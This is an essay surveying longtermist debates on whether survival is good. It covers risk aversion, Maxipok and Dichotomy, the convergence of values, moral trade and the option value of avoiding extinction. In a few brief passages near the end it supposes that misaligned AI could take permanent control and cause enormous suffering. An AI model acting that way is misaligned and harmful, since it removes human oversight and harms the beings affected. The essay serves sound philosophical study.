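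Much depends on whether the odds are exactly even or merely close. The argument about motives requires only that people will try to create happiness more often than misery, and that side effects don't outweigh the difference. It doesn't require anyone to predict particular events, so bad forecasting records don't show that the odds are exactly even. The two conditions together seem more likely than not to hold, but that is far from enough to show that the future will be very good.

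### Pettigrew's challenge

Even if the future is good in expectation, a cautious person might not want to gamble on it. Most people think it is reasonable to prefer a guaranteed 30 units of something to a 50% chance of 100 units, although the gamble has an expected value of 50. Pettigrew asks what follows if longtermists may be equally cautious about the fate of humanity.

In his model, one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. Without any intervention, there are four possible futures:

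| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | $10^{11}$ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^{4}$ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a philanthropist can leave things as they are or fund one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund reduces the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. In each case, the probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, the Happy Future Fund gains about a billion units in expectation. Using the same money to save a hundred young children would gain about 7,000 years of life, so a longtermist who maximises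 expected value should choose the Happy Future Fund.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of rational choice that allows for caution. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, $u_1$ to $u_n$. A gamble is worth its worst outcome plus a weighted share of each improvement:

$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} R\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

If $R(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected value. If $R(p) = p^2$, the theory is risk-averse, because it shrinks the weight on unlikely improvements. A 50% chance of 100 units is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is less than a guaranteed 30 units.

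Applying $R(p) = p^2$ to Pettigrew's numbers cuts the weight on the long happy future from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion and roughly doubles the weight on the long miserable future, to two in 10 million. The miserable future then has 2,000 times the weight of the happy one. Compared with doing nothing, the Happy Future Fund now loses about 18 million units, and the Quiet End Foundation gains about the same amount.

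Pettigrew gives two reasons why morality might require such caution. Perhaps each person should take the same attitude to risk when pursuing what is good overall as when pursuing their own interests. Or perhaps decisions that affect many people should reflect those people's attitudes, and most people are risk-averse. He expects many readers to reject the longtermist's theory of value, or the idea that consequences alone decide what is right, because the two combined with risk aversion imply that people should fund the Quiet End Foundation. He doesn't draw that conclusion himself and remains agnostic about which one to draw.

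Both reasons for caution are open to question. A person's preference for safety isn't obviously part of what is good for them, so it is unclear why others should have to respect it when acting on their behalf. It is even less clear whose attitudes count when the choice affects who will exist, since one decision could lead to a cautious population and another to an adventurous one.

Risk aversion also doesn't make extinction the best response. In the model, the Quiet End Foundation makes the long miserable future about one 100,000th less likely, along with every good future. A charity that made the miserable future less likely by the same proportion, without changing the chance of survival, would gain about 20 million units, slightly more than the Quiet End Foundation's 18 million. Pettigrew's argument is therefore a much better case for preventing permanent tyranny than for causing extinction,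 provided somebody can find a way to prevent tyranny at a similar cost.

### Doubting survival without wanting extinction

Someone who doubts that survival is good might give money to other causes. A commenter on the debate-week discussion found this odd and asked why, if survival is bad and so much is at stake, such a person wouldn't try to make extinction more likely. Most of these critics reject that conclusion, and uncertainty is only one of their reasons.

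DiGiovanni gives several reasons not to try to cause extinction. Violent or disruptive attempts would discredit the compassionate aim of reducing suffering. They would also betray people with other values, almost all of whom want humanity to survive, and cooperating with those people is one of the best ways to prevent terrible futures. A failed attempt could leave a damaged and hostile civilisation that is more likely than the present one to create astronomical suffering. And someone who has reached such an extreme conclusion through a long chain of speculative reasoning should suspect a mistake, especially when nearly every moral tradition condemns killing people to achieve a better overall outcome.

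Declining to fund extinction prevention involves none of this. DiGiovanni recommends working on s-risks and on improvements to the future that people with different moral views can support. St Jules also thinks it is better to help the beings who will exist if we survive than to influence whether they exist. Many longtermists who expect a good future would gladly help with that work.

Handfield's *A good exit* is a partial exception. It argues that impartial reasons for prolonging the human species are likely to reverse with time and eventually favour hastening its end. The last few generations would still have strong reasons to continue because of their own projects and attachments, so they might face a tragic conflict between those reasons and the impartial ones. But this is a prediction about our distant descendants, and it gives nobody a reason to end humanity now.

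## Are surviving futures either excellent or worthless?

A locked-in future can suit everyone who lives in it and still waste most of what was possible. For example, a rich and peaceful civilisation might permanently decide to stay in the Solar System, or to treat digital minds as property, and its citizens might see nothing to correct. If many surviving futures are middling in this way, future-shaping work has a lot to improve. But if civilisation will almost certainly get either nearly everything of value or nearly nothing, the only thing that matters is which of the two it gets.

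Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, fits the view that futures are either excellent or worthless. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* presents it as a strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarians. When Beckstead objected in 2013 that smaller changes to civilisation's course might be just as valuable, Bostrom replied that many such changes already count as existential catastrophes, because getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state is one. In a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, he added that the concept is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He gave two brief reasons for expecting this, that extinction is quite dichotomous and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over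 time. He also conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, calls the all-or-nothing claim Dichotomy. It holds that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some high value, and that no action of ours can give it any other value.

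Maxipok then follows if we can change the chance of each result and if differences within each group of futures are small compared with the gap between the groups. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, and every future without a catastrophe is worth between 99 and 100 units. At most, shaping the future could raise that value from 99 to 100, a gain of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would gain about 1 unit. If those futures were instead spread evenly between 0 and 100, their average value would be 50. Raising that average to 52 would gain 1.6 units, while the same reduction in risk would gain 0.5.

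There are better arguments for Dichotomy than you might expect. It seems hard to believe at first because, for example, an immortal world dictator could presumably choose the best possible society, the worst, or anything in between.

### Would good societies converge?

MacAskill and Assadi explain Bostrom's remark about good civilisations by comparison with a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%, because it will find and fix its mistakes.

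Advanced AI makes it more plausible that future people would aim at what is truly good. People disagree about ethics partly because they disagree about facts or reason badly, and AI advisers could help with both. Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise* describes a scenario in which each person runs billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it.

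But the dictator could learn what is valuable and not care. Even if moral beliefs automatically motivate people, a dictator who likes their present goals has a reason to avoid any adviser who might change those goals. People do something similar when they avoid lectures about giving to charity.

Today's moral agreement is weak evidence that moral views will converge. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these help with almost any goal. A civilisation with plenty of all three would have to decide what to do with them. Someone who wanted the greatest possible bliss would build a very different world from someone who wanted people to get what they prefer. *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are close together now, but they might not be after 100 miles.

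Moral progress gives somewhat more hope, but much of it happened because the people who suffered from discrimination protested and organised. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that, and someone could design digital minds that never complain.

It is also unclear what would make people's values converge. If there are objective moral truths, they might seem so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values may end up with different values. Even if two people became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including many that no human has ever had.

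A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, suggested a more specific mechanism. Suppose most decision-makers want to do what is right but are unsure what that is. Theorems about rational agreement suggest that if they pool their information, their probabilities for different moral theories will converge, and they will then aim at similar futures. This wouldn't work for people attached to particular causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, new information won't settle their disagreement. The standard theorems also assume that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, but people with different moral outlooks may not.

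Wealth might produce convergence without any change of heart. Economists call a person's preferences quasilinear if they have the form

$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

where $x$ is what the person spends on themselves, $y$ is what they spend on moral causes, $f$ levels off as spending rises, and $g$ keeps rising in a straight line. For instance, let $U = 10^7 \ln x + y$, with spending in dollars. An extra dollar of personal spending adds $10^7/x$, and an extra dollar for moral causes adds 1. This person keeps the first $10 million and gives away the rest. With $10 million they look completely selfish, but with $1 billion they give away 99%. In a civilisation millions of times richer than ours, even a faint wish to do good might therefore direct nearly all spending.

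This is a good argument that people will spend most cosmic resources on whatever they can never get enough of, but that could be a longer life, a collection of galaxies or monuments to an ideology. Competition for status could also use up any amount of wealth, because many people can want to be the richest but only one can be. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. This is only weak evidence of how people would spend cosmic resources, since they would be far richer than today's billionaires.

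### Is there a limit to how good a future can be?

Dichotomy could also be true if nearly any decent civilisation gets close to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) test this idea in *No Easy Eutopia*, where "eutopia" means a near-best future. They imagine a "Common-sense Utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth and beyond, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Intuitively, such a future achieves most of what is possible.

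MacAskill and Assadi measure value by gambles. A future is more than twice as good as Common-sense Utopia if a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of Common-sense Utopia. They find it intuitive that no future is good enough to justify giving up that guarantee for a 0.1% chance of it. Strictly, this intuition implies only that Common-sense Utopia has at least a thousandth of the best possible value. But many people would probably refuse a 50% chance as well.

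Their refusal would be a mistake if value grew in proportion to resources. Civilisation could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Anyone who thinks Common-sense Utopia is nearly as good as it gets therefore seems to need an upper limit on value. A simple example is

$$V = 1 - e^{-w}$$

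where $w$ is total wellbeing minus total suffering, measured in Common-sense Utopias. One utopia is worth 0.63, two are worth 0.86 and five are worth 0.99.

Dichotomy follows only if the limit is neither too high nor too low. If it were far higher, most surviving futures would fall well short of it. If it were much lower, the present world would already be close to it, and the long-term future would hardly matter.

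MacAskill and Assadi also object that an upper limit on value makes the best choice today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, which seems absurd. And if there are many aliens, humanity can change the universe's total value only slightly. The curve relating resources to value is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice the value humanity adds would be roughly proportional to the resources it uses.

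This is true of some curves but not of the one above. If aliens already have $b$ utopias' worth of wellbeing, adding $w$ more increases value by $e^{-b}(1-e^{-w})$. The aliens' wellbeing shrinks the value of every option by the same factor, so a second human utopia adds about 37% as much as the first, whatever $b$ is. But this curve has no lower limit and gets steeper as wellbeing falls, so ten units of net suffering are worth about −22,000. Views that limit only goodness, including this one, can easily imply that survival is bad.

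It is also unclear how to combine good and bad things. One option is to apply the limit to each separately and then subtract. Imagine that civilisation fills all but one of the $10^{22}$ reachable star systems with happiness, and the last contains as much misery as Common-sense Utopia contains happiness. The future is then worth 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The formula above avoids this problem by subtracting before applying the limit, but it creates another. A future with a million galaxies of joy, an equal amount of misery and one Common-sense Utopia would be worth 0.63, which would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible range of views makes a near-best future easy to reach.

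### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could be true for nearly the opposite reason, if the best futures are so good that all others are almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If only happiness matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy. On this view, a civilisation's future is enormously good if it makes valorium and almost worthless otherwise.

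The underlying claim, which they call the extremity of the best, is roughly that the most efficient likely uses of resources are on average more than a thousand times as good as the other positive uses. Whether this is true depends on what people are likely to make. Pointing out that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless isn't enough, because almost every arrangement also fails to be a working car, and General Motors still makes cars.

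Some people report extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments of bliss during his epilepsy in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too.

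People's choices also count against the claim. Someone might have to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Three days is roughly a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who chooses the ten good years seems to deny that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best.

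But human experience may be a poor guide to other minds. Natural selection would favor intense pain, because an animal can die within minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time. A designed mind might feel joy as extreme as the worst human pain. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about how good the best experiences can be, which seems right, since nobody has good evidence about this for every possible mind.

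### Dividing resources among groups

Even if valorium exists, civilisation might devote only part of its resources to it, since groups with different values could settle different regions of space. If 30% of resources went to valorium and the rest to things a thousandth as good, the future would achieve about 30% of the best possible value (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001). Other divisions would give other values between zero and 100%. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share would then make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think this undermines Dichotomy even if many societies converge on the best values, as long as some do not.

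One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that division could have the opposite effect. With vast numbers of groups, their differences would average out, so most surviving futures would have a similar total value. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of choosing valorium. The standard deviation of the total share choosing it is about 9.5 percentage points with ten equal groups, but only 0.03 points with a million. A future with a million groups would almost certainly achieve about 10% of the possible value, and the main question would be whether civilisation survived long enough to divide.

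This shows that division among groups needn't make futures differ widely in value. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can change the average value around which they cluster. If an earlier change in culture raised every group's chance of choosing valorium from 10% to 11%, the future would be 10% better. The commenter expected the average to be hard to influence, which is plausible if someone has to persuade the groups one by one, but less so if they all inherit the same laws or AI systems.

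### Uncertainty about the distribution

Nobody knows which of these theories is true, and MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to Dichotomy, with futures split evenly between worthless and excellent, and a 50% chance to a view on which futures are spread evenly over the whole range. Combining the two views puts 25% of the probability on the worthless group, 25% on the excellent group, and the remaining 50% evenly across the whole range, so futures in the middle still have some probability.

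They admit that this is too quick, because it assumes that an excellent future is worth the same on both views. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true and an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A future without catastrophe has an average value of $T$ if Dichotomy is true and 0.5 on the spread-out view. One project reduces the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point. Another raises 0.5 to 0.55 but achieves nothing if Dichotomy is true, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. Reducing the risk gains only 0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0075 if $T$ is 1, but about 5 if $T$ is 1,000. When $T$ is that large, someone who is unsure about Dichotomy should act almost as if it were true.

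So the question is whether the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy were true than if it were false. A believer in convergence might say yes, because societies will converge only if there are objective moral truths, and much less is at stake without them. But such truths might exist without everyone acting on them, and people who reject objective morality can also care a great deal about what happens to the galaxies. It would be odd if an upper limit on value made the best futures better, and MacAskill and Assadi find no obvious way of comparing theories on which it does.

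Theories that disagree about how good the best future is are a more serious case. Suppose two theories agree about how bad it is to stub a toe and how good ordinary uses of resources are, but the best use is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one on the first theory and only ten times as good on the second. The best future is then 100 times as good on the first theory as on the second. On a third theory, the best use might be 100,000 times as good as an ordinary one. If this sequence continues without end, and each theory raises the stakes 100 times but is only ten times less probable than the one before, each adds ten times as much to the expected value of the best future, which is therefore infinite. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this way of comparing theories because it gives so much weight to the most extreme ones.

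Moorhouse and MacAskill object to the alternative of assuming that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this assumption, that discovery should have reduced the influence of views without an upper limit on value more than a billionfold, which seems absurd. Without a good way to compare theories, the argument from uncertainty is much weaker than the one from dividing resources.

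### Value as a product of many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill think most surviving futures will fall well short of the best because many things have to go right at once. Society might have the wrong number of people, misunderstand what makes a life go well, mistreat digital minds or let whoever reaches other star systems first claim them. On many moral views, today's world already contains a mistake this serious, such as factory farming, abortion or the deaths of millions of children from preventable diseases.

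In their simple model, each of $n$ factors gets a score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_n$$

A future might score 0.95 each for happiness, freedom, diversity and its use of space, but only 0.1 for its treatment of digital minds. The average score is 0.78, but the product is 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.08. If the scores are multiplied, this single mistake removes most of the future's value.

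If a future's value is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is $(1/2)^5$, or about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand scores above 0.48. If the best feasible future scores 0.48, the average future is about 6.5% as good, and only about 1.5% of futures are more than half as good. Most futures are close to zero, but there is no second peak at the top. Work to shape the future can also help from any starting point, because raising one score from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the future 20% better whatever the other scores are.

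A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one needn't be barren or neutral. Our own world might be worth that little even if all its harm and pain were removed.

The low average depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get other things right. If all five scores were always equal, the average would be 1/6, more than five times as high. About 13% of futures would score above 0.5, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the factors are independent.

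The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing. This is a major omission. A better model would let only the balance of happiness and suffering go below zero, because if other scores could too, two negative scores would multiply to make a positive one. If that balance were −0.5 and the other four scores were 0.9, the future would be worth about −0.33, and raising any of the other scores would make it worse. The review similarly argues that work that increases humanity's power could do harm if people would use that power badly.

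The same review argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only $10^{-20}$ of the value of a near-best one, so shaping the future would be astronomically more important than survival. But more factors also make a perfect score less realistic. With 100 independent factors, the expected value is about $10^{-30}$, and even the 99.99th-percentile future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as the best feasible one, scores only about $10^{-29}$. The expected value is still about a tenth of the best feasible value, although it comes almost entirely from extremely rare successes. The best feasible future is more than 100 trillion times as valuable as the median one.

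### When moral trade could rescue a mixed world

If people don't converge, they might still get most of what they want by trading. Suppose 99% of people would be content with a Common-sense Utopia that fills the Milky Way, and 1% are total utilitarians who want as many flourishing lives as possible. If everyone keeps an equal share of space, the utilitarians get 1% of what they hoped for. But they could offer the majority their own share of the Milky Way, and perhaps other goods the majority wants soon, in return for the other galaxies. Both groups would then get almost everything they want. *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that advanced AI will make such bargains easier by finding them and enforcing contracts between people who don't trust each other.

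Groups can also share the same resources. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. A minority that cares about digital minds might also pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so is cheap.

Trade helps much less when two groups each want every galaxy for a different and very specific purpose. If both groups care about worship but follow different gods, there may be no activity that satisfies both, and each might do better trading with an environmentalist. So if the correct moral view demands as many resources as possible, the outcome depends heavily on how much its followers own before trade begins. If only a few people hold power, the correct view may have no followers among them. A majority might also ban the goods that a minority values most.

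Bargaining also creates an incentive to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If people carried out even a small share of such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of what trade achieved, especially on views that give bad things extra weight. *Convergence and Compromise* recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up some other benefits. It also recommends giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since that could be enough to secure a near-best future by their standards.

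In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of these arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%, after further analysis. The figure is a judgement rather than the result of a model, but it is low enough to leave a great deal of room for improvement.

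### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger principle than Bostrom proposed. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best, and a rule of thumb can be useful without always being right. In MacAskill and Assadi's version, any action in the highest-stakes decisions that has nearly the best overall impact also has nearly the best existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Someone could show that this is false without knowing how to find better projects than those they would choose by following Maxipok.

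Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy much more plausible. On this view, most lock-ins that predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already favour preventing them. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

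The product model gives this view some support. With five independent factors, about 80% of surviving futures are less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. If all of these count as catastrophes, Maxipok covers much of what people hope to achieve by shaping the future. But its verdicts then depend heavily on where the threshold is set. Improving a future from 9% of the best feasible value to 11% would count as averting an existential catastrophe, while improving one from 2% to 9% would count for nothing, even though it would make that future more than four times as good.

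Someone who rejects Dichotomy might still defend Maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophe has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that if even global dictatorships eventually fade, only extinction has permanent effects. The right rule would then be to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, with or without humans. That rule wouldn't support most work on AI alignment, which many followers of Maxipok consider the top priority.

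Maxipok may also be easier for people to agree on. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. This advantage matters more to governments that have to act together than to a donor choosing between two research projects. But agreeing on the goal doesn't settle how to reach it. A reader of the version in Forethought's newsletter points out that people who want to reduce existential risk still have to choose between slowing AI development and trying to solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system.

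## Does survival keep the chance to correct mistakes?

Nobody can be sure whether the future will be excellent, middling or terrible. A natural response is to keep humanity alive and leave the question to later generations. They will probably know more than we do, and if they conclude that civilisation is doing harm, they can change its course or even end it. Extinction cannot be reversed. Survival therefore seems to have option value, which is the extra value an action has because it keeps a later, better-informed choice open.

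Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is "great option value" in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. A year later, MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, pointed out that a surviving humanity can always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, shrink its population. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, a master's thesis in philosophy, quotes both passages and criticises the argument. Its premises are roughly these:

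1. We are unsure what is good, and so unsure whether humanity's future will be good.
2. Later people may know better.
3. If humanity survives, later people can act on what they know.
4. If humanity goes extinct, nobody can.

The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute. Another intelligent species might evolve after us, but as Rozendal notes, nobody could choose to make that happen after learning that our extinction had been a mistake. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises, particularly the third.

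### What irreversible choices cost

The idea of option value comes partly from environmental economics. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners could estimate the expected future benefits of the forests and of the road, then compare the estimates as if they were certain. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for planners who don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about developing wild land.

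Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it for farming or leave it standing, and that clearing is irreversible. Farmland is worth 60 units in each period. The forest is worth 50 in the first period. In the second, it will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, depending on whether it turns out to contain a useful plant. (These numbers are invented.)

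Clearing the forest now is worth 60 + 60 = 120 units, while leaving it for now is worth 130. If the owner leaves it, the first period is worth an expected 50. By the second period the owner will know whether the forest contains the plant, and will clear it only if it doesn't, so that period is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 on average. An owner who ignored the chance to learn this would value leaving the forest at only 110, because they would expect to clear it in the second period for 60, which is more than the forest's expected value of 50.

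If $k$ is the second-period value of keeping the forest and $c$ is the value of clearing it, the option value is

$$E[\max(k,c)] - \max(E[k],E[c])$$

In the example, this is 80 − 60 = 20 units. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can't do worse on average than someone who chooses before. Clearing the forest now makes this information useless, so the owner should subtract 20 units from the value of clearing. That reduces it from 120 to 100, which is less than the 110 that waiting seemed to be worth.

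Economists often call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept based on people's dislike of risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, emphasises that it isn't a separate kind of value, because an owner who planned both periods properly would already have included it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* makes the same point about human survival. A perfect estimate of the future's value would already allow for later changes of course. So if an estimate assumes that our descendants will fix most of their mistakes, adding option value would count it twice.

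Fisher also explains that an option has value only if its owner will learn something and be free to act on it. Rozendal illustrates the need for that freedom with a thought experiment. You have one hour to decide whether to press a button that would end all sentient life. You think happiness and suffering take the same amount of energy to create and that future people are more likely to pursue happiness, so you don't press the button, and it disappears. Thirty years later, scientists prove that suffering takes much less energy to create. This discovery might reverse your judgement, but it helps only if somebody can still change how civilisation develops.

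### How a civilisation differs from a forest

Applying this model to humanity requires care. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the owner would learn the same things at the same time whatever the owner decided. But we might learn some important facts about civilisation only by taking the risks we are unsure about. For instance, companies may have made billions of digital minds of a certain kind, and come to depend on their work, before it becomes clear whether those minds suffer.

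Waiting can also close off options. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a government that delays can avoid wasting money it could never recover, but the climate may warm irreversibly in the meantime. A surviving civilisation could similarly pass a point of no return while still working out what to do. Preventing extinction keeps one decision open, but that civilisation can still make other irreversible decisions.

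The forest's owner also has the same goals in both periods, whereas our descendants, who would make the later choice about the future, may not share ours. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve natural assets. It makes sense to save a forest for people who might love it, but knowing that future people will have plenty of options doesn't reassure someone who worries that they will be cruel. Survival has option value only if later people's choices are better than ours by the standards we would accept after careful reflection.

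The size of option value also varies a great deal, so knowing that an option exists tells us little about how much it should affect a decision. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for avoiding irreversible investments holds more widely than economists generally recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

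### A two-stage example

A simple model shows how much correction would be needed to make survival worthwhile for someone who is pessimistic about the future. If humanity survives, the future is good and worth $+G$ with probability $p$, and otherwise it is bad and worth $-B$. People in a bad future correct it with probability $q$. Here, correcting it means bringing its value to zero, for example by having no more children and winding civilisation down peacefully. Extinction is also worth zero. The value of survival is then

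$$V = pG - (1-q)(1-p)B$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5, $G$ is 100 and $B$ is 150. If nobody ever corrects a bad future ($q = 0$), survival is worth 50 − 75 = −25 units. If people always do ($q = 1$), it is worth 50. The option to correct can therefore add as much as 75 units, and each percentage point of $q$ adds 0.75. Survival breaks even when $q$ is one third. If $q$ is only 5%, survival is worth about −21 units, only about 4 units more than with no option to correct.

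Someone more optimistic would think survival is good even without the option. If $B$ were 80 instead of 150, survival would be worth 10 units with $q$ at zero. So the option value argument matters most to people who would otherwise doubt that survival is good.

The probability $q$ applies only to bad futures. Suppose people in good futures would certainly notice and correct any serious mistake, while people in bad futures would have a 5% chance of doing so. The average chance that civilisation is able and willing to correct itself would then be 52.5%. Using that average as $q$ gives survival a value of about +14 units, but the correct value, using 5%, is still −21. A thoughtful and open society's ability to change course doesn't raise this value, because that society is already in a good future.

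### Why the option may be missing when it is needed

Critics of the option value argument think $q$ is low because the societies most likely to correct a terrible future are the least likely to have created it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether later people could decide not to settle space if settling it would do more harm than good. Those people would need good values and a good understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on their conclusion despite strong economic reasons to expand, and coordinate well enough to stop any group from setting off alone. Being slightly wiser than us wouldn't be enough, because they would need all of this at once. But people who met all these conditions would probably settle space in a fairly good way anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents,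 such as misaligned AI, who would decide worse than we would.

They illustrate this with made-up numbers for the value of settling space. In this example, there is a 50% chance that we would conclude after careful reflection that preventing suffering matters most, and a 50% chance that we would also value creating happiness. Separately, there is a 50% chance that the people in control will be indifferent to what we care about, and a 50% chance that they will have exactly the values we would reach.

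| What we would conclude | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

The average of the four outcomes is −3.75. If good people would decline to settle space whenever it was bad, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, so the option to decline is worth 2.5 units. If the indifferent people would do the same, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. Good people therefore provide less than a tenth of the value of a reliable option, because they would use it only to avoid the −10 outcome, which was already fairly mild.

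Rozendal makes a similar argument by separating ability from motivation. An ageless ruler has the ability to change course but not the motivation, while a world of competing companies and countries may contain many people who want to change course but can't agree on how. The option exists only if humanity has both, and a humanity with both is unlikely to be heading for disaster. Rozendal accepts a few possible exceptions, in which wise and capable people discover that the future will be bad and can't improve it in any other way.

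The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* applies this reasoning to the worst outcomes. To correct mistakes, people in a dystopia would need the ability and motivation to reflect carefully and coordinate. The post's objection is, "If they did, why would these worlds be so dystopian?" It also quotes other critics, including DiGiovanni, who gives two examples of how humanity could lose the option while intelligent life survives. People might settle distant star systems before they had thought collectively about ethics, and then find it very hard to coordinate across those distances. AI systems might also take permanent control and cause enormous suffering themselves.

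Lukas Gloor, also quoted in the post, criticises people who think that even a small credence in optimistic moral views, perhaps 1–20%, makes preventing extinction a top priority. They reason that if the optimistic views are right, humanity gains a wonderful future, and if they are wrong, our descendants will find out and stop. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the future is worth 100 units, and a 90% chance that it is worth −20 unless somebody corrects it, which happens with probability $q$. Survival is then worth 10 − 18(1 − $q$) units, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds about 44%. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from things going unexpectedly wrong and passing a point of no return, rather than from the considered decisions of careful altruists, so $q$ could easily be lower than that.

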